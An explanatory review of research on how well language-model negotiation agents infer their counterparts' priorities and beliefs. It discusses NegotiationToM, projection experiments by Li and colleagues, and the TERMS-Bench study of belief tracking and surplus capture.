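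Asking a model to predict its counterpart's move can improve its play, although not always because the prediction is right. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. The employer, a program that adapted to the player, chose whether to inspect. In one condition, the models had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

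This change raised GPT-4.1's average from 0.37 to 0.56 points per round, about the same as people's 0.55. DeepSeek rose from 0.36 to 0.50 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.28 to 0.45. Only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance; DeepSeek predicted at chance level and Gemini below it. Before the change, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek had shirked in almost every round, so much of the benefit may have come from varying their moves.

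GPT-5 scored 0.53 without being told to predict anything. It also beat people at a version of rock, paper, scissors, whether the opponent was simple or sophisticated. Some agents have the prediction step built in. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), one module predicts the partner's next action and passes the prediction to another module, which chooses the agent's action. This at least ensures that the agent has a prediction available when it decides.

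### Questions about real negotiations

*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of this kind built from real negotiations. It has about 13,800 questions on 395 conversations in which two people played campsite neighbors dividing up food, water and firewood. The questions follow each conversation round by round. Desire questions cover how a person ranks the three items, and belief questions cover how that person thinks the other ranks them. Intention questions cover what a speaker is trying to do with a remark, such as build rapport or find out what the other side needs.

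The best models were far behind people:

| Measure | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 63% (GPT-4) | 91% |
| Beliefs | 58% (GPT-4) | 91% |
| Intentions (score out of 100) | 40 (Claude 2.1) | 84 |
| All three correct | 4% (Claude 2.1) | 44% |
| Desires correct throughout a conversation | 18% (GPT-4) | 75% |
| Beliefs correct throughout a conversation | 14% (GPT-4) | 75% |

GPT-4 could often identify someone's priorities at a given moment but rarely did so correctly throughout a whole conversation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the gap between the two may be much smaller in today's models. The newer models in Kuru and colleagues' study estimated preferences about as well as counting programs did, but they worked from lists of offers, so their scores can't be compared with GPT-4's.

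Graduate students determined the correct answers by reading the conversations, which limits what even a perfect score would mean. In one conversation, a participant says they really need food, then proposes in the next round to take all the firewood. The students changed that participant's top priority from food to firewood. The participant's actual priorities were assigned at the start and couldn't have changed, so the students were recording how those priorities appeared to a reader.

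In the same conversation, the students also assumed that each participant believed whatever the other had revealed. "What does A think B wants?" therefore always had the same right answer as "What does B want?" Questions like these are a poor test of whether a model notices that one negotiator has misread the other.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their test only observed and did not bargain. *DialToM* (2026) goes further and has models forecast where a dialogue will lead, but a forecast is still literal theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' definition. A good score on either test is evidence that a model can follow a negotiation, which is useful, but it is not evidence that the model would ask the right questions or make a better offer.

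### Four ways to find out what an agent believes

When a buyer proposes to meet the seller halfway on everything, a researcher can't tell whether the buyer has misjudged what the seller wants without finding out what the buyer believed.

The simplest way to test whether a model understands its counterpart's goals is to ask it, then compare its answer with the counterpart's real priorities. However, the result can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In NegotiationToM, GPT-4 identified 63% of desires correctly when one prompt contained all three questions about them, 40% when the questions came separately, and 20% when it had to give a ranking. With separate questions, it sometimes named the most and least important items but said there was no information about the third.

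Asking a model to predict its counterpart's choice can also change how it plays. GPT-4.1 switched moves in 4% of rounds when it played without predicting and in 70% when it first had to predict the employer's choice. Researchers can avoid affecting the negotiation by questioning a copy of the agent about a frozen transcript, but the copy's answers may still be only weakly related to the agent's offers.

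Researchers can read an agent's reasoning instead of asking it a question, but de Haan and colleagues note that models don't always write down the reasoning they actually used. The companies behind GPT-5 and Claude also show only summaries of the reasoning, and GPT-5's summaries often left out most of it. If a model explains its answer afterwards, the explanation may be new reasoning. In one test, a boy put toys in a box and wrote "nike shoes" on it. Claude, answering without reasoning first, said the boy would believe that the box contained shoes, but when asked why, it changed its answer to toys. Written reasoning can also contain competing ideas, so a researcher could easily mistake a passing thought for a settled belief. Grok 3 mini, for example, listed four possible explanations for one sarcastic remark.

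A third option is to have another model read the transcripts and label what each agent seems to believe. This is much faster than using people, but the judge has nearly the same task as the models in NegotiationToM, where the best one matched the students on only 58% of beliefs. Newer judges may be far more accurate, but they still see only what the agent wrote. If the buyer knows that price matters most to the seller and hides this to bargain harder, the judge may conclude that the buyer doesn't know. Using several judges won't help if they all draw the same wrong conclusion from the transcript.

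Finally, researchers can infer an agent's strategy from its moves. Sohail and colleagues compared each player's choices with those of several simple programs. One learned only which of its own moves worked well, another predicted the opponent from its past moves, and a third also accounted for how its own moves would influence the opponent. GPT-4.1 most resembled the first program when it simply played and the third when it had to predict the opponent.

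The program that best fits a model's choices can still fit them poorly. The one that best fitted DeepSeek's choices worked in 66% of rounds when the researchers ran it, while DeepSeek had worked in 1%. Several explanations can also fit equally well, especially in a negotiation, which has far fewer moves than a simple 150-round game. For example, a buyer who offers to meet halfway may be responding to the seller's goals or may just like even splits. One way to check is to tell the buyer what the seller really wants and see whether its next offer changes.

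## How accurate are agents' counterpart models, and where do the errors come from?

Li and colleagues checked counterpart models against the counterparts' real preferences. They found that after reading a whole negotiation, a language model correctly named the counterpart's top priority only about half the time.

The model made some of the mistakes by projecting its own priorities onto the counterpart, since it was more accurate when their priorities happened to match. But projection seems to explain a minority of the errors, and it can't easily explain why agents so often overlooked an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing.

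### Negotiations with known answers

Li and colleagues used a program to generate 40 scenarios, each a job offer or a supplier contract. Each scenario had five issues with five possible settings each, giving 3,125 possible deals. Two issues were tradable, one was opposed, one was compatible, and one mattered little to either side. The two sides always had different top priorities. A side's reservation value was 30% of the best score it could get.

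The agents ran on two families of language models. The paper doesn't name them, so we can't tell how they compare with today's best models. The models played each scenario twice, then swapped roles and played it twice more. In each pair of runs, the agents had to be truthful about their priorities in one and could misrepresent them in the other. This made 160 negotiations in total. On every turn, an agent saw its own points, its reservation value and the conversation so far. It then wrote a message, proposed a complete deal and decided whether to accept the other side's latest proposal.

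The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. But the average deal wasted 20.5% of the points the two sides could have earned together. For comparison, the buyer and seller in the earlier example would waste 29% by meeting halfway on everything, and 14% by making only one of their two mistakes.

Only 0.7% of the deals, or one in 154, were on the Pareto frontier. This is a strict test, because a single poorly chosen setting can take a deal off the frontier. In 76.6% of deals, the agents didn't choose the setting that both sides liked best on the compatible issue, so changing that one setting would have made both better off.

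Li and colleagues compared these results with a simple baseline, which was to pick a deal at random from all those that both sides would accept:

| Measure | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best setting chosen on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents lost slightly less joint value than random picks did, a difference too large to be chance. On the other two measures, the researchers could not distinguish the agents' choices from random ones.

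Lying was not the main reason agents wasted joint value. Agents that had to be truthful still wasted 19.5% of it, compared with 21.6% for agents that could mislead, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Someone who hired one of these agents would probably not notice the loss, because the conversations were polite and nearly always ended in agreement. Li and colleagues therefore recommend judging such agents by how their deals compare with the other possible deals, not by how often they reach agreement. This comparison is easy in an experiment, but a company that doesn't know its supplier's priorities can't calculate what a better deal would have been worth to both sides.

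### What a reader learns from the transcript

After the negotiations, Li and colleagues froze the transcripts and had a single language model, the reader, analyze them. They don't name this model either. The reader received the list of issues, one side's private points and the transcript. It then estimated the other side's priorities, weights and reservation value, listed the issues it judged compatible, and reported its confidence.

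The researchers repeated this in nine versions for both sides of every negotiation, which gave 2,880 sets of answers. Because the transcripts did not change, the researchers could vary one thing at a time, such as the reader's own points, and see whether the answers changed.

In the standard version, the reader took the role of one negotiator. It named the other side's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. Its full rankings had a correlation of 0.49 with the true ones (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). It identified the compatible issue in 36.9% of cases.

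The reader's estimates of the reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points, and nearly all of them were too high. We can infer that they were too high from another version of the test, in which a change to the prompt raised the average estimate by 1.10 points and the average error by 1.09. The two would rise by almost the same amount only if nearly all the estimates were already above the true value. That value was about 30 points, so a typical estimate was probably a little over 50. A buyer who made this mistake in the earlier example would expect the seller to refuse an even split worth 50 points, when the seller would accept anything above 30.

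The reader was almost as confident when it got the top priority wrong as when it got it right, averaging 0.52 and 0.54 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with this problem couldn't rely on its own confidence to decide when to ask another question.

Some transcripts may not have contained enough evidence to identify the counterpart's top priority. A typical negotiation had six turns, so each side made only about three proposals, and in half of the negotiations the agents were free to mislead. The study doesn't compare the agents with an ideal Bayesian reader of the same transcripts, so it's hard to say how many of the errors were avoidable.

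When Li and colleagues addressed the reader as an outside analyst instead of a negotiator, it named the top priority correctly 53.8% of the time, which is not clearly different from 51.2%. They conclude that negotiating the deal itself gives an agent no advantage in understanding its partner.

This conclusion is too strong, because the reader hadn't negotiated in either version. Each negotiation paired two model families and only one model did the reading, so at least half the time the reader was playing a negotiator from another family. The comparison shows that changing the reader's role in the prompt made little difference, but it doesn't show what an agent learns by bargaining.

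Taking part in a negotiation can make people worse at judging the parties' interests. Thompson (1995), in *They saw a negotiation*, found that neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests. When observers sided with one party, greater involvement made their judgments less accurate.

### Changing only the reader's own points

If a buyer agent cares most about delivery and thinks the seller does too, it may be projecting its own priorities, or the seller may have talked about delivery a lot. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues kept the transcript the same and changed the priorities of the agent reading it.

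The researchers again used the outside analyst, who had a personal stake in similar deals but hadn't written any of the messages. If they had instead given a negotiator a new table of points, a buyer who had fought for fast delivery would have had a table that gave few points for it, and the reader might have reacted to the contradiction.

Suppose the analyst reads the negotiation between our buyer and seller to work out what the seller wants. The seller's weights are 50 for price, 30 for delivery and 20 for the contract. In the mirror version, the analyst has the same weights. In the inverse version, the analyst has opposing priorities, such as 20 for price, 30 for delivery and 50 for the contract.

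The seller's messages, offers and true priorities are identical in both versions. An analyst who relied only on the messages and offers would give the same answer both times. An analyst who projected would correctly answer "price" in the mirror version but wrongly answer "contract" in the inverse version. A gap in accuracy between the two versions is therefore a sign of projection.

The reader named the top priority correctly 66.6% of the time in the mirror version and 51.6% in the inverse version. Given the margin of error, this 15-point gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 19 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It stayed between 13.8 and 17.5 points regardless of which model family played which role.

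This is strong evidence that the reader projected its own priorities onto the counterpart, but the reader did not simply copy them. Copying would have given the right answer every time in the mirror version, where the reader was wrong in a third of cases.

We can estimate roughly how much projection mattered. Suppose the reader copies its own top priority with probability *p*, and otherwise uses the transcript and is right with probability *a*. Copying is always right in the mirror version and always wrong in the inverse version, so:

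*p* + (1 − *p*)*a* = 0.666

(1 − *p*)*a* = 0.516

This gives *p* = 0.15 and *a* ≈ 0.61. By this estimate, a reader with opposing priorities would improve from 52% to 61% if it stopped projecting, and would still be wrong 39% of the time. Projection is probably a matter of degree, so these numbers are only a guide. Li and colleagues call projection the specific way in which the models fail, but going by their figures, most of the errors have other causes.

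The analyst was 53.8% accurate with the original negotiator's points, close to its accuracy in the inverse version. This makes sense because the two sides in every scenario had different top priorities, so copying gave the wrong answer with the original points too. Li and colleagues warn that a theory-of-mind test will overstate models' ability if its characters want similar things. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar and opposing preferences.

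People also project their own priorities onto opponents, perhaps more strongly. *Egocentrism drives misunderstanding in conflict and negotiation* (2014) reports three experiments in which people negotiating over several issues thought the issues that mattered most to them also mattered more to their opponents, whether or not this was true. In one experiment, their estimates of the opponent's interests were more closely related to their own interests than to the opponent's real ones. The reader in the study by Li and colleagues seems to have relied more on the evidence than these participants did, since even with opposing priorities it was right more than twice as often as a random guess.

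People's estimates improved when the experimenters drew their attention to the opponent's interests instead of their own. Li and colleagues suggest something similar for agents, such as making an agent commit to a hypothesis about its counterpart before it sees its own points, but they didn't test this.

### Tone and status

To compare projection with the influence of other irrelevant details, Li and colleagues varied two of those details, starting with tone. They rewrote the counterpart's messages to sound either assertive or accommodating, without changing the offers. The reader identified the counterpart's top priority correctly 52.5% of the time with assertive messages and 47.2% with accommodating ones. This gap is about a third the size of the one between the mirror and inverse versions.

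Agents may be right to let tone affect their estimates of a counterpart's priorities, because insisting on a price is usually better evidence of a seller's priorities than mentioning it politely. The messages were rewritten under instructions to keep every claim and position the same, and the researchers checked that the numbers still matched. But it is hard to make a message gentler without making its demands sound less important.

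The reader's accuracy on the top priority was 52.8% whether the counterpart was described as senior or junior. However, its estimate of the counterpart's reservation value was slightly higher for a senior counterpart than for a junior one, by 1.1 points.

Li and colleagues chose seniority to avoid testing stereotypes about protected groups. They caution that the result doesn't show whether a reader would also ignore a counterpart's gender or ethnicity.

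### Predicting a belief that is wrong

In the last of the nine versions, the reader played a negotiator and said what its counterpart believed about it. Li and colleagues compared this answer with what the reader had reported when it played the counterpart. The two answers agreed on the top priority 72.5% of the time, although the counterpart's belief was correct only 51.2% of the time.

An agent can correctly predict what its counterpart believes even when that belief is wrong. If the seller cares most about price but keeps writing about delivery, the buyer may conclude that delivery matters most to the seller, and the seller can predict this by rereading its own messages.

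An agent that assumed its counterpart knew its true top priority would always answer with that priority, and it would be right as often as the counterpart was, which was 51.2% of the time. The reader did much better, so it must have used the conversation to work out what impression it had made.

In Li and colleagues' averages, an agent predicted its counterpart's beliefs better when those beliefs were true. When asked what its counterpart believed, the agent named its own true top priority in 68.8% of cases. Combined with the other two reported averages, this implies that it correctly predicted at least 90% of its counterpart's correct beliefs and between 44% and 54% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy on the wrong beliefs was still well above chance, but the averages don't quite support the paper's claim that an agent remains accurate about its counterpart's belief precisely when that belief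 is wrong.

A more serious problem with the 72.5% figure is that the same reader model gave both answers after reading the same transcript. If it misunderstood a message when playing the buyer, it could easily misunderstand it the same way when playing the seller, and the answers would match. Li and colleagues think both answers come from a shared record of the conversation, and that neither side has much of a model of what the other privately wants. This is plausible, but some of the agreement may come from using the same model for both roles. A second reader from another model family would help settle this.

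The figures also suggest that agents expect to be better understood than they are. The reader expected its counterpart to identify its top priority in 68.8% of cases, but the counterpart did so in 51.2%. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003), in *The illusion of transparency in negotiations*, found a similar tendency in people. Negotiators trying to hide their preferences overestimated how much they had revealed, and experienced negotiators trying to communicate some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners had understood them. A buyer agent that makes this mistake may never say that delivery matters most, because it expects the seller to know already.

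### Seeing a conflict where there is none

The agents did worst on the compatible issue, where they only had to notice that both sides wanted the same thing. People make the same error, which psychologists call the incompatibility bias. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) gives the example of a company that wants to train its employees to do more kinds of work. The employees want the training too, because it would make their jobs more secure. But they may assume that anything good for them must be bad for management, and settle for less training than either side wanted.

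Bazerman describes a simulation by the psychologist Leigh Thompson in which pairs of people negotiated over eight issues. Both sides wanted the same outcome on two of the issues, but 39% of the pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of them. When people did agree on the outcome they both wanted, they often thought they had beaten the other side.

The agents missed their one compatible issue in 76.6% of deals. The human pairs had two compatible issues to miss, so their average failure rate per issue was at most 39% and may have been as low as half that. The tasks differed, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the agents were better than people at noticing shared interests. Li and colleagues point out that the agents made this mistake without any competitive feelings to overcome.

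Projection is not a good explanation for this error. When both sides want a three-year contract, a buyer that assumes the seller shares its preference will be right. To miss the agreement, it has to assume that the seller wants the opposite. The reader's own points also made almost no difference. The reader identified the compatible issue in 34.1% of cases in the mirror version and 35.3% in the inverse version. Changing the tone or the counterpart's status had little effect.

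The study shows that the error is common but not what causes it. Perhaps agents treat every issue as something to compromise on, so a buyer who wants three years offers two to look flexible. They may also copy the pattern of the human negotiations in their training data. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

Thompson and Hastie found that, among human negotiators, missing a compatible issue seems to be unrelated to expecting completely opposed interests. That expectation may come from projection. Bottom and Paese (1997), in *False consensus, stereotypic cues, and the perception of integrative potential in negotiation*, argue that negotiators expect direct conflict because they infer the other side's preferences from their own.

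Bottom and Paese gave some negotiators cues based on stereotypes about what the other side would want. These negotiators expected to find trades and quickly reached very efficient deals. Even when the stereotype didn't fit the counterpart, their deals were no worse than those of people who received no cue. Negotiators may therefore benefit just from expecting the other side's priorities to differ from their own, even if they are wrong about the details. Researchers could easily test this on language models by adding a sentence to the prompt.

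Noticing that both sides want the same thing on an issue doesn't guarantee that they will agree to it. The reader identified the compatible issue in 36.9% of cases, but only 23.4% of deals had the setting that both sides wanted. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments on this kind of failure in people and reports that they sometimes accept a worse outcome even when they realize that their interests are compatible.

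### Are better counterpart models linked to better deals?

It would be natural to expect that the negotiations with the most accurate counterpart models produced the best deals. Li and colleagues checked this by splitting the 154 deals into a more accurate and a less accurate group:

| Measure | More accurate | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Best setting chosen on the compatible issue | 26.7% | 18.8% |

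The more accurate group did slightly better on both measures. But the difference in joint value is tiny, and with so few deals in each group, the difference on the compatible issue could easily be due to chance.

Even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret, because two agents that happened to explain themselves clearly might both reach a better deal and leave a more readable transcript. The scores also measure the reader's accuracy, not the negotiating agents'. An agent may have understood its counterpart well but left little sign of it in the transcript, or the other way round.

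The link seems stronger among the people Thompson and Hastie studied. But those participants reported their own beliefs, so the same people supplied both the beliefs and the deals.

The results may not generalize well because every scenario had the same mix of issues and nothing changed during the talks. In a real negotiation, a rival supplier may appear halfway through, or the two sides may care about working together again. These conditions could make a counterpart easier or harder to understand. A long relationship provides more evidence about what someone wants, but it also gives their priorities time to change.

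To test whether a better counterpart model causes better deals, researchers have to improve the model before the bargaining starts. Li and colleagues suggest doing this by varying how much an agent knows about its counterpart's preferences. Agents can use such information to form an accurate model, as *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports, but they also have to turn it into better offers.

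## Do an agent's beliefs improve during the talks, and what would perfect beliefs be worth?

Li and colleagues measured what a model could learn from a finished transcript. To test whether an agent's beliefs improve during bargaining, researchers have to ask the agent for its beliefs in every round and compare them with the truth. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TERMS-Bench* by using a program as the counterpart and choosing its hidden goals themselves.

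The agents' beliefs didn't improve over ten rounds, and giving agents the best possible beliefs usually did little to raise their earnings. But the two sides bargained only over a price, so the experiment can't show what accurate beliefs are worth when there are trades to find.

### A counterpart with known goals

The agent buys or sells one item at a price between 0 and 100. According to the TERMS-Bench website, it knows its own reservation value, and the two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds. The counterpart has three hidden properties: a reservation value, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. An urgent counterpart concedes faster and accepts more readily. The stance affects how the counterpart responds to the agent's offers. A conciliatory counterpart rewards firmness, while an aggressive one exploits quick concessions but also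 penalizes an agent that barely concedes.

After the program chooses its move, GPT-5.2 writes a message to go with it. The message's tone may reveal the counterpart's stance, but the message has no effect on the price.

The prices alone can be hard to interpret. In each round, a neutral seller gives up a fraction of the distance between its last price and its reservation value. If the buyer hasn't recently conceded, this fraction is 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency. Suppose a seller with a reservation value of 40 and an urgency of 0.5 opens at 80. It gives up 26% of the distance and asks for 69.6. A seller with a reservation value of 52 and an urgency of 0.9 that also opens at 80 would give up 37% of a shorter distance and ask for the same price. In the next round, the first seller would ask for about 62 and the second for about 63. The program adds random noise to its prices, which can easily hide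 such a small difference.

Zhang and colleagues created six families of counterparts:

| Family | Prices | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Depend mainly on the hidden properties | Reflect the stance |
| Taciturn | Same as Candid | Always neutral |
| Expressive | React more strongly to the agent's recent offers | Reflect the stance |
| Strategic | Same as Expressive | Always neutral |
| Stochastic | React moderately, with a lot of noise | Reflect the stance weakly |
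| Adversarial | React very strongly | Always negative and pressing |

For example, if the agent has been conceding 10 points a round, a neutral Candid counterpart gives up 21% of its remaining distance instead of 26%, and a neutral Expressive one gives up only 17%. The agent never learns which family it is facing.

Each family appeared in three situations: an ordinary negotiation in which a deal was possible, one in which the counterpart was in more of a hurry, and one in which no price was acceptable to both sides. Every agent played 100 negotiations for each combination, or 1,800 in total. All the agents faced the same scenarios, playing the buyer in half and the seller in the other half.

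Zhang and colleagues call 12 of the 13 models frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other was GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. All 13 were available by May 2026, so the results may not hold for newer models.

Every frontier model reached a deal in at least 95% of the negotiations where one was possible. They differed more in how much of the surplus they captured, which is the gap between the two reservation values. If a buyer would pay up to 70 and a seller would accept as little as 40, the surplus is 30 points, and a buyer who pays 50 captures 20 of them, or 67%. The frontier models captured between 52% and 69% on average. GPT-4o-mini captured 19%, less than the 27% captured by a simple program that gave up 1% of its remaining distance each round.

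### Beliefs from round to round

Along with each move, the agent gave its best estimates of the counterpart's reservation value and urgency, and a probability for each stance. Zhang and colleagues averaged three errors:

belief error = (reservation error + urgency error + stance error) ÷ 3

The reservation error is the distance from the true value as a fraction of the price range, and the urgency error is the distance on the scale from 0 to 1. The stance error is a Brier score, a standard measure of how good a set of probabilities is:

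stance error = ½ Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the agent gives to stance *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the true stance and 0 for the other two. An agent that gives each stance a probability of one third scores 0.33. An agent that gives the true stance 0.1 and a wrong one 0.8 scores 0.73, so a confident mistake scores worse than an even guess.

For every frontier model, the average belief error stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds. Stance error was the largest component. In a breakdown for ten of the models, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.36, about what an agent would score by giving all three stances equal probability. The models gave the highest probability to the correct stance 39% to 46% of the time. An agent that always answered "aggressive" would be right about 41% of the time, because 80% of Adversarial counterparts are aggressive.

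Some of this is excusable, because Taciturn and Strategic counterparts reveal nothing about their stance in their messages. But in the Candid and Expressive families, the messages are good evidence of stance. With the default settings, a conciliatory counterpart sends a friendly message about 75% of the time, a neutral one 25% and an aggressive one 2%. An agent that knows these rates should raise its probability that the counterpart is conciliatory from 33% to 73% after a single friendly message.

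The models estimated reservation values better. The frontier models in the breakdown were off by 11 to 13 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini by 22. However, the two reservation values were typically only about 25 points apart, so even a frontier model's error was about half the range of possible deals.

The rise in average belief error over time is weaker evidence that beliefs get worse than it looks. Most negotiations ended well before the tenth round, and those that lasted tended to be difficult, so the average for round nine covers a small and unusually hard subset, while the average for round one covers every negotiation. The average error could rise even if beliefs improved slightly within each negotiation. A fairer test would follow the same negotiations from round to round. In that test, an ideal Bayesian reasoner's stance error should fall or stay the same on average.

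The agents may also have had to work out the counterpart's stance again in each round. An agent received up to six earlier rounds of prices, messages and its own moves, but the listed inputs don't include its earlier estimates. A written record of those estimates would fill this gap and might well make the agent's beliefs more accurate.

More accurate beliefs didn't reliably go with better results, though:

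| Model | Surplus captured | Belief error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 0.229 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 0.228 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60% | 0.237 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60% | 0.212 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 0.236 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 0.242 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52% | 0.247 |
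| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 0.251 |

Across the 12 frontier models, those with more accurate beliefs tended to earn slightly more surplus, but the correlation between surplus and belief error was weak (about −0.24) and could easily be due to chance with so few models. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but came ninth in surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and came fifth.

One reason may be that the belief error weights all three properties equally, although some matter more than others. Of the ten models in the breakdown, GPT-4o-mini had the best urgency estimates and by far the worst reservation estimates. Its overall belief error doesn't show this difference, which probably matters a good deal when the agents are negotiating only a price.

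### Informative messages, lower earnings

Candid and Taciturn counterparts set prices the same way and differ only in their messages. The same is true of Expressive and Strategic counterparts. Zhang and colleagues could therefore measure what informative messages were worth to an agent by subtracting its average share of the surplus against Taciturn and Strategic counterparts from its average share against Candid and Expressive ones.

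All 13 models earned less when the messages contained useful information. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, and for nine of the models it was clearly larger than chance would explain.

Informative messages shouldn't hurt a good negotiator, who could always ignore them and bargain on the prices alone. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressing ones led them to bargain badly in other ways. This fits how the program works, because a conciliatory counterpart rewards firmness, so responding to a friendly message with a generous offer is a mistake.

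Three models also negotiated without any messages. Claude Opus 4.6's share of the surplus rose from 67% to 71%, Grok 4.20's from 59% to 63% and GPT-4o-mini's from 19% to 22%. Only Grok's gain was clearly larger than chance, although Claude and Grok both got clearly better prices in the deals they made. GPT-4o-mini's gain didn't recur in a larger run. Removing the messages changed the belief errors by less than 0.011. The messages therefore seem to have changed how the agents bargained while giving them little information about the counterpart.

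This penalty may be smaller outside the experiment. When Zhang and colleagues used real products and prices from Amazon, it shrank for all 11 models they tested and disappeared for three. A well-known market price may be a more reliable guide for an agent than the counterpart's tone. The counterpart is also a program that can't take offense or return a favor, so an agent loses nothing by staying firm when the program is friendly, though the agent might lose something with a person or in a long business relationship.

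### The value of perfect beliefs

Zhang and colleagues ran the same negotiations under four conditions to separate misjudgments of the counterpart from poor offers and from information that nobody could have worked out.

In the base condition, the agent draws its own conclusions from the prices and messages. In the oracle-posterior condition, it also receives a summary of what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe at that point. The summary gives the expected reservation value with a 90% range, an estimate of urgency and a probability for each stance. In the revealed-type condition, the agent learns the true values. In the last condition, a reference program called the oracle replaces the agent and calculates its best move by working backwards from the final round.

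If *U* is the average number of points earned in each condition, the agent's shortfall splits into three parts:

*U*(oracle) − *U*(base) = inference + uncertainty + control

inference = *U*(posterior) − *U*(base)

uncertainty = *U*(revealed) − *U*(posterior)

control = *U*(oracle) − *U*(revealed)

Suppose an agent earns 10 points by itself, 11 with the ideal beliefs and 14 with the true values, while the oracle earns 15. Of the 5-point shortfall, 1 point comes from inference, 3 from uncertainty and 1 from control.

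The oracle-posterior condition is a good test of state tracking because it gives the agent a perfect belief tracker, with advantages no real tracker would have. The ideal reasoner updates correctly after every move, knows the rules the counterpart follows, and has direct access to the tone and posture that GPT-5.2 had to put into words.

The shares of the shortfall for four models were as follows. I calculated the control shares for Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7 and the uncertainty share for GPT-4o-mini by subtracting the other shares in each row from 100%. I did not calculate any of the inference shares.

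| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Perfect tracking closed 18% of the gap to the oracle for Claude Opus 4.6 and almost none of it for Claude Opus 4.7, and it made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the surplus, about 76% of what the oracle captured. By a rough calculation, closing 18% of the gap would have added about 4 percentage points to its share of the surplus.

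Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models' main obstacle was uncertainty. Their oracle doesn't know the true values either. It works from the same ideal beliefs and also knows how the counterpart is likely to respond to each offer, so the models' shortfall against it doesn't show that the offers and messages lacked the information they needed. With beliefs as good as the oracle's, Claude Opus 4.7 still had 99% of its shortfall, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 still had 82% of theirs. Most of the shortfall came from difficulty choosing good offers when the models weren't sure about the counterpart.

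Claude Opus 4.7's negative control share means that it beat the oracle after learning the true values. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to the coarse grid of possible values that the oracle uses in its calculations. But an agent that knows the counterpart's exact reservation value also has an advantage over the oracle, which has to estimate it.

Another experiment shows how much that one number matters. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini more and more information about the counterpart:

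| Information given | GPT-5: surplus | GPT-5: belief error | GPT-4o-mini: surplus | GPT-4o-mini: belief error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 52.2% | 0.237 | 21.0% | 0.250 |
| The program's rules | 57.2% | 0.226 | 18.9% | 0.248 |
| Rules and family | 58.5% | 0.220 | 17.5% | 0.244 |
| Rules, family, urgency and stance | 61.5% | 0.037 | 18.0% | 0.127 |
| All of these and the reservation value | 96.7% | 0.026 | 17.6% | 0.007 |

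Knowing the program's rules should make Bayesian updating much easier, because the rules supply the likelihoods. Yet GPT-5's beliefs hardly improved, although it captured 5 percentage points more of the surplus. It may have used the rules to choose its offers without using them to work out what the counterpart was like.

GPT-5's belief error fell by more than 80% when it learned the counterpart's urgency and stance, but its share of the surplus rose by only 3 points. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that inaccurate beliefs weren't what held the agents back. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5, which still didn't know the reservation value. Once it knew that value, its share rose to 97%. Accurate beliefs were worth a great deal to GPT-5, as long as they were precise and included the reservation value.

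GPT-4o-mini is a much clearer case of an agent that can't use the information it has. It captured only 18% of the surplus, even with everything in its prompt and almost no belief error.

Better advice on how to bargain may help more than better beliefs. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, a program that repeatedly tests and rewrites prompts, to improve GPT-5's instructions. The final instructions were to start well away from its reservation value, concede in small and shrinking steps, and turn down bad deals. GPT-5's share of the surplus rose from 67% to 78% in 1,800 test negotiations, closing 38% of the gap to the oracle. This gain was about twice as large as the best one in the oracle-posterior experiment, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the models and settings differed.

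Records of past negotiations with the same counterpart could still help. In one version of the test, agents bought from five suppliers over 50 periods and met each supplier about ten times. They received their last estimate of that supplier and a summary of their earlier deals. Five of the seven models turned $100 into at least $380, but this could reflect good bargaining in general. Running the same sessions without the summaries would help check this. Zhang and colleagues describe that comparison but left it out of the published results.

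### What a single price leaves out

A single price is an opposed issue, so a more accurate model of the counterpart can help an agent reach a deal or take a larger share, but can't make a deal worth more to both sides. TERMS-Bench has no equivalent of the earlier example's trade between price and delivery, or of the contract length that both sides wanted.

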